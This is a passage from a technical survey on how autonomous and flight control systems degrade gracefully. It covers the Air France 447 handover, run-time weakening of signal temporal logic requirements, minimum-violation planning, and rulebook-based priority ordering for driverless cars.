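The two accidents show that the choice of control law depends little on how much danger the aircraft is in. Flight 1549 had almost no thrust, but it stayed in normal law because it had electrical power and reliable speed readings. Flight 447 had two working engines and plenty of altitude, but it lost its stall protection because its speed readings were unreliable for about a minute at most.

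### Handing over at the worst moment

The co-pilots of flight 447 had to take over the flying without warning, at night, in cloud and turbulence. They had no reliable airspeed readings, the aircraft responded to roll inputs in an unfamiliar way, and the protection that could have caught a mistake was gone. A single fault had caused the handover and these problems, and the co-pilots also had to diagnose it.

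Neither pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 ft and knowing that the warning was coming. In cruise, the angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the warning threshold. A pilot who is used to normal law has little reason to learn how narrow that margin is.

The BEA found that the design's safety depended on the crew first controlling the flight path, then diagnosing the fault and choosing the right procedure. On flight 447, the crew's failure to control the flight path also prevented them from diagnosing the fault. In effect, the pilots were the backup for the automation. Hitt and Mulcare's warning about common-mode failures applies here too, because the blocked probes both disabled the automation and deprived the pilots of the information they needed to take over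 from it.

A longer handover would have given the pilots more time to understand the situation, but the computers had already lost the data they needed to keep flying normally. Switching rules can help in some systems, but here a simple instruction to hold a safe pitch and thrust would probably have been more useful. Airbus's procedure included one for pilots to memorise, but Air France had trained its crews to use it at low altitude, which may have led them to associate it with avoiding the ground.

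### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was to the probes. Air France had begun replacing the model fitted to flight 447 before the accident, and finished by 11 June 2009. EASA then banned that model from A330s and A340s, and limited each aircraft to one of the same maker's newer probes. Mixing two makes reduces the chance that the same ice will block all three probes, and also makes each blockage less likely.

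Air France also added a simulator session in the summer of 2009. Crews practised flying in alternate law at high altitude, approaching a stall until the warning sounded, and landing without airspeed readings. In September, Airbus recommended that all operators include high-altitude practice in both normal and alternate law.

In 2012 the BEA recommended that EASA ensure crews train in every control law and face surprises in the simulator. It also asked regulators to consider several changes to cockpits:

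- a message that identifies the fault the computers have detected;
- a visual stall warning and a display of the angle of attack;
- flight director bars that return only when a pilot switches them back on, and that never contradict a stall warning;
- a stall warning that still works at very low measured speeds.

These proposals would make the loss of protection easier to recognise and survive. None included a request for Airbus to keep the stall protection running using doubtful airspeed readings.

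EASA's test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator, and the agency kept its existing rating of the failure as "major". Such tests can show that a pilot can fly the aircraft in alternate law. They are much weaker evidence of how a crew will react when the autopilot disconnects unexpectedly at night, because test pilots evaluating a known failure are prepared for it.

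## How does a controller find the smallest relaxation it can still satisfy?

Airbus's engineers wrote the A330's control laws before any flight, so in an emergency the computers only have to select one. A fixed list works less well when conditions worsen gradually. An underwater vehicle might need 6 seconds to find its pipeline again in slightly murky water and 14 seconds in very murky water. Chu and Garlan therefore have the vehicle calculate during the mission how far to weaken a requirement and what to do to meet the weaker one.

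### Requirements with adjustable numbers

The method uses parametric STL, in which letters can replace the numbers in a formula. "Regain contact within *T* seconds" is a parametric formula, and choosing a value for *T* turns it into an ordinary STL requirement. A letter can also stand for a threshold, as in "for the next second, thrust always exceeds *p* newtons".

The designers set an optimal and a minimal requirement for each parameter. Anything stronger than the optimal requirement would bring no extra benefit. For the underwater vehicle, the optimal requirements are contact within 5 seconds and more than 100 N of thrust, and the minimal ones are 15 seconds and 50 N. At any moment the vehicle works to a current requirement between the two, such as contact within 7 seconds.

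RELAX, an older requirements language described by Jon Whittle and colleagues in 2010, expresses flexibility without numbers. Its operators include AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE and AS MANY AS POSSIBLE. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) discusses one of its examples, a smart fridge that must communicate with as many food packages as possible instead of all of them. RELAX interprets such phrases with fuzzy logic. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) explains that a function assigns each outcome a degree of satisfaction based on how far it departs from the ideal. If regaining contact within 5 seconds scored 1, taking 15 seconds scored 0 and the score fell evenly in between, 10 seconds would score 0.5.

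*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* criticises requirements such as "as early as possible" as vague. The phrase technically allows the event to happen at any later time, and an engineer can only claim that the system satisfied the requirement to some degree. That may be acceptable for a fridge, but a vehicle's operators need to know when it has failed to meet a requirement, so somebody has to choose the lowest acceptable degree. The minimal requirement in parametric STL makes that choice explicit from the start.

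### The degree of weakening

To compare possible relaxations, Chu and Garlan define the degree of weakening as a behaviour's robustness value under the new requirement minus its value under the old one. In the earlier thrust example, lowering the threshold from 100 N to 70 N raised the robustness value from −20 to +10, so the degree of weakening is 10 − (−20) = 30.

For a threshold, this is the distance between the old number and the new one. By this measure, a threshold of 70 N weakened the requirement more than the vehicle needed. The lowest reading was 80 N, so any threshold below 80 N would have passed, and the smallest possible weakening was slightly more than 20 N.

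That calculation used past readings, but a controller has to choose its requirement before it has the future ones, which depend partly on what it does next.

### Solving for the requirement and the actions together

The controller predicts the readings with an environment model, a set of rules for calculating the next state from the current state and an action. The underwater vehicle's model covers its position and velocity, the thrust available from each combination of working thrusters, and the estimated position of the pipe. Given a sequence of actions, the model produces a predicted run, and the controller can calculate that run's robustness value under any requirement.

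When the software detects a listed event, such as a thruster failure or a drop in visibility, it sets up an optimisation problem with two sets of unknowns: the parameters of the new requirement and the sequence of actions. A solution must meet four conditions:

- the past part of the run matches what the sensors recorded;
- the future part follows the model;
- the parameters stay between the optimal and minimal requirements;
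- the whole run satisfies the new requirement.

Among the solutions that meet these conditions, the software picks the one that weakens the requirements least. Because the calculation includes the past, time already spent searching for the pipe counts toward the deadline, and the deadline does not restart whenever the vehicle recalculates.

Suppose the vehicle is 22 m from the pipe and must get closer than 10 m to regain contact. In murky water it can safely approach at no more than 1.5 m/s. At that speed it is still 14.5 m away after 5 seconds, so it cannot meet the 5-second requirement. It is exactly 10 m away after 8 seconds and 9.25 m away after 8.5 seconds. If the model works in half-second steps, 8.5 seconds is the shortest deadline the vehicle can meet.

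Chu and Garlan write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. All its constraints are linear, and some of its variables can take only whole-number values. The whole numbers represent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the vehicle is close enough to the pipe at a given step. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, set out a standard way to do this. Let *m* be the margin at one step, here 10 minus the distance in metres, and let *z* be a variable that can be only 0 or 1. With a large number such as 1,000, two constraints link them:

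- *m* ≥ 1,000 × (*z* − 1)
- *m* ≤ 1,000 × *z* − 0.001

The first constraint forces the margin to be at least zero when *z* is 1, and the second forces it below zero when *z* is 0. In each case, the other constraint has no practical effect. "Eventually" means that at least one *z* in the time window equals 1, and "always" means that they all do. A 15-second window with half-second steps needs 31 of these variables for a single condition. Longer windows and nested conditions need many more, so solving time limits the method.

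To recover, the software looks for the largest strengthening of the current requirement that the model predicts the vehicle can satisfy. Suppose the water clears after 2 seconds, when the vehicle is 19 m from the pipe, and it can then approach at 4 m/s. It will be 9 m away at 4.5 seconds, so the software can restore the original 5-second requirement. It can't tighten the requirement to 4.5 seconds, because the optimal requirement sets the upper limit. Engineers usually design degradation and recovery separately and then write extra logic to coordinate them. Here a single formula with two limits covers both, and engineers can change the requirement without rewriting the logic.

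### The underwater vehicle experiment

Chu and Garlan tested the method on a simulated vehicle that follows and inspects a pipeline. They generated 100 random scenarios that varied the water visibility, the timing of failures, the number of usable thrusters, and the positions of the vehicle and the pipe. They compared the method with TOMASys, an existing framework that responds to each problem with actions fixed at design time. For example, when the TOMASys vehicle lost sight of the pipe, it dived by a preset amount.

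| Measure | Run-time weakening | TOMASys |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of pipeline inspected | 86.10 m | 49.63 m |
| Standard deviation | 36.68 m | 23.30 m |

The average gain is far larger than chance would produce over 100 scenarios. With run-time weakening, the standard deviation was larger in absolute terms but slightly smaller relative to the mean (43 per cent, against 47 per cent for TOMASys). The vehicle also did better on cumulative robustness, which Chu and Garlan measured against the minimal requirements during degradation and recovery. Cumulative robustness is close to what the method optimises, so the length of pipeline, a measure that came with the simulator, is more convincing.

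The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from weakening the requirements. Unlike TOMASys, the new method both planned its actions with a model and adjusted its requirements, and Chu and Garlan credit both. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a third vehicle that planned with the same model but kept its requirements fixed. That vehicle could still have maximised its robustness value when it could not reach zero, and might have inspected nearly as much pipe.

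The calculations added an average of 0.35 seconds to each control cycle, which lasted 0.5 seconds. Chu and Garlan noticed no delays, but that average leaves little room for cycles that take longer than usual. The method would also be too slow for the car in the earlier example, which had only 0.15 seconds to spare on the dry road.

The solver failed to find a solution in fewer than 2 per cent of adaptation cycles. At two cycles a second, a rate of 2 per cent would mean one failure every 25 seconds while the vehicle was adapting. Chu and Garlan's suggested remedies include simplifying the model's constraints, widening the range of allowed requirements and adding a simple fallback action. Widening the range is questionable if it means lowering the minimal requirement, because the designers had already decided that anything weaker was unacceptable. The fallback action is easier to justify because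 it keeps the vehicle under control without changing that minimum.

### What one predicted future leaves out

A solution shows that the vehicle can meet the weaker requirement if events follow the model, but not that it will do so however the water, the thrusters or other vehicles might behave.

In the example above, the model predicted an approach at 1.5 m/s and the vehicle set a deadline of 8.5 seconds. If an unmodelled current slows the approach to 1.3 m/s, the vehicle will still be almost 11 m from the pipe at that deadline. It will need 9.5 seconds, so it has to weaken its requirement again. This is likely to happen when a controller looks for the smallest relaxation, which leaves no room for error. Recalculating every cycle corrects the vehicle's actions, and a second weakening does little harm while the deadline is well short of 15 seconds. If the deadline is already near 15 seconds,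 the same current would make the vehicle fail its minimal requirement.

The simulation tested this weakness only lightly. Chu and Garlan used a deterministic model, which gives exactly one next state for each action, and they read the simulator's source code to check that the model largely matched it. A real vehicle would face currents that they had not anticipated or modeled.

They conclude that the method is poorly suited to non-negotiable safety-critical requirements, such as collision avoidance in smart vehicles. A vehicle that sights the pipe late loses some inspection time but can make up for it afterwards, whereas a collision can't be made up for. For such requirements, designers need a guarantee that covers every disturbance they consider possible, even if the resulting behaviour is more cautious.

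The predicted run can also break the requirement between the solver's checks. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) tested an earlier mixed-integer procedure for repairing infeasible requirements. In one example, a robot had to enter a region within 2 seconds and stay there for 8. It could not arrive before 3.75 seconds, so extending the deadline by 1.75 seconds would have been enough. The procedure extended the deadline but also cut the stay to 6.2 seconds. The planned path then left the region by 5 mm between two checks that it passed. In drone tests, the procedure finished 30 of 54 runs, and 26 of the 30 solutions violated their repaired requirements between checks.

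Chu and Garlan's program also predicts in steps, so it could have the same problem. If a vehicle's acceleration never exceeds *a* and the checks are Δ*t* apart, the vehicle can cross a simple position limit by at most *a*Δ*t*²/8 between two checks that it passes. Malik's robot could accelerate at 1 m/s² and the checks were 0.2 seconds apart, so the bound is exactly 5 mm. For a car braking at 8 m/s² with checks every half second, it is 25 cm. A designer can allow for this by tightening the limit by the same amount before solving.

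Malik's own method avoids time steps by converting the timing requirement into a condition on the starting position and speed, then checking that condition directly. In the main drone test it took about 0.26 milliseconds, while the mixed-integer procedure took 4.5 seconds. All its repairs held continuously but were much larger than necessary. For the robot, it kept the full 8-second stay and extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds instead of 1.75. It also failed to certify about 44 per cent of the starting states from which a drone could have met the original requirement, so a controller using it would often degrade unnecessarily.

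Designers can check more possible futures if they do the work before deployment. *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of the degraded system and a deadline it may not meet. A model checker, software that searches a model's possible behaviours for a violation, finds a run that misses the deadline. The algorithm extends the deadline just enough to accept that run, then checks again. It stops when no violating run remains or when it finds a run that no extension could accept.

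In their example, a foraging robot had to return to its base within 3 time units. In the first check, no deadline worked, because the modelled robot could switch forever between scanning for food and moving towards it. Real robots run out of charge, so Andrew and colleagues added a battery to the model and a rule that sends the robot home when the battery is low. Four rounds of weakening then gave a deadline of 20 time units, which every behaviour of the revised model meets.

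They also examined 419 requirements from eight case studies, including a lung ventilator, a drone and an aircraft engine controller. In 124 of them, the algorithm could adjust a time limit. One of these requires the ventilator to keep running for 120 minutes after a power failure. If a worn battery could guarantee only 90 minutes, the designers would know exactly how far the ventilator fell short of the regulation. Most of the other requirements use plain "always" or "eventually", which have no time limit to adjust.

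The algorithm changes one time limit at a time, and an engineer has to choose which. It also covers only the kinds of degradation the engineer has modeled. It could still complement Chu and Garlan's method, because designers could use it to check in advance whether a minimal requirement such as 15 seconds is achievable after each failure they expect.

### Relaxing deadlines and dropping tasks

The degree of weakening works well for thresholds but poorly for deadlines. In the pipe example, robustness is a distance in metres, so the degree of weakening is in metres too, even when the parameter is a time. Suppose the vehicle approaches at full speed for 5 seconds, which brings it to 14.5 m and gives a robustness value of −4.5 under the original deadline. It could then come within 9.9 m at 8.5 seconds, or slow down and get there at 15 seconds. In both cases the robustness value under the new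 deadline is 0.1, so the degree of weakening is 4.6 whether the delay is 3.5 seconds or 10.

Buyukkocak and Aksaray measure the relaxation in time instead. They keep thresholds on position fixed, which makes sense for a robot that must pick up an object at a particular place. If the robot must visit a region at some point in a time window, they allow the window to grow in either direction. If it must stay in a region throughout a window, they allow the window to shrink. They express each change as a fraction of the largest change the user allows, then average these fractions over all tasks to get the overall relaxation.

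The simulated robot had three tasks it could not complete on time. The user allowed each task's time window to change by up to the window's length, counted in one-second steps including both ends.

| Task | Original window | Relaxed window | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit region A | 32–42 s | 28–42 s | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| Stay in region C | 47–67 s | 53–67 s | 6/21 = 0.29 |
| Visit region B | 77–87 s | 77–89 s | 2/11 = 0.18 |

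The average relaxation is 0.277. For comparison, Buyukkocak and Aksaray also maximised time robustness, an existing measure of how far a behaviour could shift in time and still satisfy the requirement. This gave an average relaxation of 0.465 for shifts in one direction and 0.461 in the other. Time robustness depends on the worst violation, so reducing the others does not improve it, whereas reducing any violation lowers the average.

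A controller that minimises the average relaxation can also give up a task altogether. In a second example, a robot had to be on the right throughout one window, on the left at some time in a second window, and back on the right in a third. Maximising time robustness made it late for all three. When the controller minimised the average relaxation instead, the robot skipped the first task and completed the other two on time, for a score of 0.33. Dropping a task counts as weakening in the strict sense, because every behaviour that completes all three tasks also completes the last two.

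Chu and Garlan consider a system to have failed if it needs more relaxation than the minimal requirement allows. Buyukkocak and Aksaray instead remove any task that needs more than its allowed relaxation, and the mission continues. That is reasonable for a delivery that can wait. But their average gives every task equal weight, so the program would also have dropped the first task if it had been to keep clear of a runway.

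The method took 39.2 seconds to solve the three-region example on a laptop, whereas maximising time robustness took more than 10 minutes in either direction. The mission lasted only 120 seconds, so a robot could use the method to plan before it set out, but not to replan after a thruster failed.

### When two functions conflict

A requirement can become infeasible even if nothing has broken, because two software functions can require conflicting actions. Engineers often develop functions such as navigation and emergency landing separately, and each works correctly until both are active at once. The usual solution is to rank the functions and ignore the lower-ranked one. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) instead weakens one or both requirements until a single set of actions can satisfy both.

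In the first case, a drone carries an organ for transplant. One function keeps it flying fast enough to arrive in time, and another makes it land when the battery falls below 40 per cent. The designers allowed the landing threshold to drop to 20 per cent but did not allow the delivery requirement to be weakened. In the second case, a surveillance drone has to stay more than 10 m from a pursuing drone. Whenever it comes within 20 m of the edge of its permitted area, it also has to move back beyond that distance. Both distances could shrink to 2 m.

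Chu and colleagues simulated 25 random scenarios for each case. Averaged over both requirements, weakening gave higher robustness values than ranking, but for the organ drone the averages were negative with both methods. A drone cannot partly land, so weakening can only change when it stops flying towards the hospital and starts looking for a landing place. With the lower threshold, the drone also uses battery charge that the designers had reserved for landing safely.

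Chu and colleagues had expected weakening to protect the minimal requirements better than ranking does, but the results did not support this. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position from which it could not avoid crossing the boundary, so the solver had no solution and the software fell back on one of the two original actions. Measured against the original 20 m, the worst robustness value for the boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with ranking. If distance counts as negative outside the area, the drone ended up about 2 m outside with weakening and about 26 m outside with ranking. Weakening did much better on this measure, but both methods broke the minimal requirement.

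Chu and colleagues concluded that when one function is critical, such as emergency braking in a car, it may be better to rank that function first. Weakening requirements suits functions of similar importance whose users can tolerate a temporary loss in each.

When a controller relaxes several requirements, it must also weigh the relaxations against each other. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, give each negotiable rule a slack variable, which measures how far the car may violate the rule. They first find the plan with the smallest total slack. Every unit of slack counts the same, so a metre of intrusion into an emergency lane adds as much to the total as a metre of lost distance from a cyclist.

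In one of Wu and Lyu's simulations, a car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. Under the plan with the smallest total slack, the car turns slightly into the emergency lane. This breaks the lane rule as little as possible, but leaves the car close to the other vehicle's path. Wu and Lyu therefore add a second stage, which allows somewhat more slack and compares the plans by risk. They calculate the risk to each road user from the probability of a collision, its severity and how vulnerable that person or vehicle is. Under the resulting plan, the car accelerates and steers further into the emergency lane, which breaks the traffic rule by more than the minimum but gets the car out of danger sooner.

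The result depends heavily on which rules the designer makes negotiable. In both of Wu and Lyu's simulations, the only non-negotiable rule was to stay within the drivable area. In one, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car while an ambulance approached from behind, and the rule to keep 2 m from the pedestrian was negotiable. The second stage could add up to 4 m of slack to the minimum total, so the constraints alone would have allowed the car to hit the pedestrian. The car avoided the pedestrian only because the controller also compared risks.

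## Which rule should give way first?

Wu and Lyu's first stage treats all negotiable rules as equally important. Many engineers instead rank the rules, so that a car breaks the less important ones first. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two real incidents in which a car's behaviour implied such a ranking. When a scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, the car swerved into the next lane and almost crossed into oncoming traffic, giving up its lane position to avoid a collision. The ranking in the second incident is much harder to defend. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which put passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road.

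### The least unsafe path to the goal

In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues considered a car that can reach its destination only by breaking a rule, for example because a stalled vehicle blocks its lane. Minimum-violation planning looks for the path that reaches the destination with the least rule-breaking. If several paths tie, it chooses the quickest.

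The method represents each rule as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of labels and accepts or rejects it. Labels such as "right lane", "left lane" and "sidewalk" describe the path. The automaton for "do not travel on the sidewalk" rejects any sequence that contains "sidewalk".

Rejecting a path doesn't help a planner if every available path breaks some rule. Reyes Castro and colleagues therefore add moves that let the automaton skip an offending stretch of the path for a penalty equal to the rule's weight multiplied by the time the car spends on that stretch. The path's level of unsafety for that rule is the lowest total penalty at which the automaton accepts the path. If a rule has a weight of 1 and the car breaks it for 6 seconds, the path scores 6.

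Their simulated car had three classes of rules, listed here from the most important to the least:

1. Do not travel on the sidewalk.
2. Do not cross a solid centre line.
3. Do not travel in the wrong direction (1 per unit of time), and do not cross a dotted centre line (10 per crossing).

The planner adds scores within a class but never across classes. It compares two paths on the first class and compares them on the second only if they tie. This is lexicographic order, as in a dictionary. A path that scores (0, 1, 25) beats one that scores (0, 2, 3) because it crosses the solid line once instead of twice.

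The algorithm searches for a path by picking random positions and headings, joining nearby ones with curves the car can drive, and recording the least unsafe route it has found to each. It keeps improving these routes as it adds samples and converges on the best path with probability 1. Until it converges, the car may break rules that it could have kept. In one simulation, the best path after 60 seconds of computing scored 28.3 in the third class. After 120 seconds, the algorithm had found a long detour that scored only 1.6.

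Weights still matter within a class. In another simulation, the car had to pass two obstacles in its lane. Without the dotted-line rule, it returned to its lane between them. With the rule, it stayed in the oncoming lane, because that path scored 84.1 and returning scored 87.4 (lower is better). If the designers had set the penalty for each crossing at 6 instead of 10, the car would have returned to its lane between the obstacles.

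Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a driverless golf cart on a university campus in Singapore. The cart, travelling at about 10 km/h, used the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own.

This method never relaxes two requirements. The planner discards any path that hits an obstacle, and every path must reach the goal. The second requirement is questionable for a passenger car. If the only way through were the sidewalk, the planner would send the car along it, because it has no option to wait for the road to clear.

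### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) treat progress towards the goal as one more rule that can give way. They developed the approach at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome satisfies the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility, because a car has to choose the least bad outcome even when all of them are terrible.

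How a violation is scored matters as much as the rule itself. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h, and the score is 1 if the car ever exceeds it and 0 otherwise. Once the car has reached 46 km/h, speeding up to 90 does not make the score any worse. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For a collision with a person, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body. Braking would lower this energy score for the wet-road car in the earlier example.

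A rulebook combines these rules with a priority order, which may leave some pairs unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and of animals as an example of two rules a designer might leave incomparable. Rules can also have equal rank, and the designer can then merge them into a single score.

One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Censi and colleagues apply this test to a car that meets an obstacle in its lane, much like the badly parked vehicle in Singapore. In the table, each violation scores 1.

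| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c: pass with enough clearance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d: pass even wider | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks first, path length ranks last, and clearance and lane-keeping rank between them but are incomparable with each other. Path a is then the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, so the planner may choose either. If the designer ranks clearance above lane-keeping, the planner chooses c, and with the opposite ranking it chooses b. Censi and colleagues ran their planner with both orders. With clearance ranked higher, the planned path crossed the lane boundary, and with lane-keeping ranked higher, it stayed in the lane and passed close to the stationary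 vehicle.

The rank of the blockage rule also matters. If it ranked below clearance and lane-keeping, the best choice would be to stop well short of the obstacle and wait, possibly for hours.

In another test, the planner received input indicating that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. Censi and colleagues then ranked avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those that others cause. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, which reduced the company's liability but made the crash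 more severe because the impact speed was higher.

A rulebook ranks every outcome, so it has no equivalent of Chu and Garlan's minimal requirement. The planner can always choose the least bad plan, but the ranking does not show whether that plan is acceptable. The designers have to set the limit on what is acceptable separately.

### Strict priority and weighted sums

If a rulebook ranks every pair of rules, outcomes are compared lexicographically, as in minimum-violation planning across classes. A common alternative is to use a weighted sum of the scores. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes such weighted formulations as rulebooks in which all the rules have equal rank.

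The two methods can choose different plans. Suppose clearance ranks above lane-keeping, lane-keeping ranks above speed, and a car has two possible plans.

| Plan | Clearance | Lane-keeping | Speed | Sum with weights 10, 1, 1 | Sum with weights 20, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Strict priority selects plan B, because B keeps the clearance rule and A does not. The weighted sum selects A when the weight on clearance is below 13 and B when it is above 13.

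A designer who chose 10 may have meant only that clearance matters much more than the other rules. But with that weight, the car will give up 0.1 of clearance whenever this saves more than 1.0 on the other two rules combined. Nobody explicitly approved this trade, and nobody may notice it until the car meets a situation like this one. The trade also depends on the units. If the clearance score is in metres and an engineer changes it to centimetres without adjusting the weight, plan A's sum rises from 1.0 to 100 and the car switches to plan B.

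A larger weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If plan A's clearance score were 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 130 before the car chose B. When violations can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight reproduces strict priority in every case. An ordinary weighted sum therefore generally allows trade-offs between priority levels, as Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues note in *Lexicographic Descent*.

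Strict priority has the opposite fault, because it allows any loss on the lower rules for a tiny gain at the top. If plan A came 1 mm too close to an obstacle, the car would still choose plan B and break both other rules. A car's sensors can't reliably measure a gap to the nearest millimetre, so measurement noise could determine which plan it follows. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two plans that score (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). Strict priority selects the first, although its advantage on the more important rule is negligible and its score on the other rule is 50 times worse.

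### Planning with twelve ranked rules

Halder and colleagues reduce this oversensitivity by sorting each violation score into one of a few intervals. Two plans whose scores fall in the same interval tie on that rule, so the next rule decides between them. The designer chooses the intervals and so decides which differences are too small to matter. Two almost equal scores can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so the intervals make such reversals rarer but do not eliminate them.

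The rounded scores also let the planner combine all the rules into one number without losing their order of priority. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a broken-down vehicle, where avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third.

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
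| Overtake without returning to the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision score, plus 4 times the progress score, plus the lane score. This is a weighted sum, but it preserves strict priority because the scores are whole numbers with upper limits. The progress score is at most 6 and the lane score at most 3, so together they add at most 27, which is less than the 32 added by one collision.

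The full planner had twelve rules written in STL. The most important kept the car's speed and steering within its physical limits. The next rules required the car to avoid collisions and make way for ambulances. Lower rules covered safe distances, lanes, right of way, speed limits, traffic flow and comfort, and the last rule was to keep to a schedule. Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with the usual method, which finds the best score for the first rule, then optimises the second without letting the first get worse, and so on.

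The new planner averaged 0.38 seconds per plan, against 4.9 seconds for the usual method. The usual method also failed to find a plan in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. Where it succeeded, the two planners' plans were almost equally good. Some of the failures probably occurred because Halder and colleagues' implementation of the usual method generated random plans and discarded any that did worse on an earlier rule, which can leave none to choose from.

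Even 0.38 seconds is slow for a moving car. In the detailed intersection simulation, the car replaced its plan every 0.2 seconds, so a real car with the same computing speed could not replan that often.

In these tests, the collision rule had only two levels, satisfied and violated. If all plans end in a collision, they tie on that rule, and the planner then compares them on the rules about ambulances and safe distances without considering impact speed. Halder and colleagues point out that designers can define the levels with other intervals. Several levels based on impact energy would make the planner prefer the gentler collision.

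They also recommend using this planner only after an ordinary planner, and possibly a method for repairing its plans, has failed to find a plan that satisfies every rule. A safety operator or an automatic checker should then approve the new plan. If it is rejected, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This check can set the limit that a rulebook lacks, provided such a manoeuvre is still possible.

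### Changing the weights during the search

Penlington and colleagues found another weakness in optimising one rule at a time. Many solvers improve a plan in small steps and stop when no small step helps, even if a very different plan would be better. When a solver optimises only for the top rule, it may stop at a plan that leaves no good way to satisfy the lower rules.

Penlington and colleagues' method, Lexicographic Descent, keeps all the rules in a weighted sum throughout the search. The weights start close together, and the lower rules gradually lose influence relative to the higher ones. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the weighted sum ranks any two plans as strict priority would. They prove that the search approaches plans where no small change would better satisfy the top rule, the same guarantee that the older method gives. They do not prove that it finds the best plan overall.

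Penlington and colleagues tested both methods on 150 ordinary driving scenarios from a Waymo dataset, with five ranked rules. The methods tied in 117 scenarios. In two of the others, the older method made the car leave the road and stop. They then built a harder scenario and ran 15 variants of it. In this scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The table gives the average violation scores.

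| Rule, from highest to lowest | Ordinary driving: new method | Ordinary driving: one rule at a time | Cut-in: new method | Cut-in: one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions and keep clear | 0.0006 | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0001 |
| Stay on the correct carriageway | 0.00003 | 0.19 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Obey the speed limit | 0.0011 | 0.0084 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Arrive on time | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
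| Keep to the lane | 0.0068 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.026 |

In ordinary driving, the new method did better on every rule. In the cut-in scenario, it changed to the free lane in 14 of the 15 variants, while the older method always stayed behind the traffic. Penlington and colleagues judged the new method preferable in 13 variants. In one of the other two, the car briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the other the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder.

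The averages are less favourable to the new method, which scored worse on the three highest-priority rules in the cut-in scenario. Applying strict priority to the averages would therefore favour the older method. For a safety-critical system, the size of the rare failures matters more than the number of wins, and a count of 13 wins out of 15 gives driving onto the shoulder the same weight as arriving slightly late.

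The search also stopped long before it reached strict priority. Each plan took 480 steps, after which the published formula gives each rule only about 2.2 times the weight of the one below it. With those weights, a car choosing between the two plans in the earlier example would pick A, which violates the strict order.

### Who sets the order?

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations should set the most important rules and priorities, those concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers. Manufacturers could then decide the rest. Their software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals.

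Rulebooks suit this division of labour. A regulator could publish a partial order, and a company could refine it by ranking incomparable rules, merging rules of equal rank or adding new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes can reverse a strict preference in the original rulebook. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse such a preference, so engineers would have to re-examine the car's earlier choices if they added a high-priority rule.

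But a partial order leaves companies free to disagree. If the regulator doesn't rank clearance against lane-keeping, one company's cars may squeeze past a parked van while another's cross the line. Existing guidance may not settle the matter either. In the Singapore case from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the handbooks prohibit crossing the line but only suggest leaving a gap, which favours staying in the lane. Someone standing beside the parked vehicle would probably prefer the gap.

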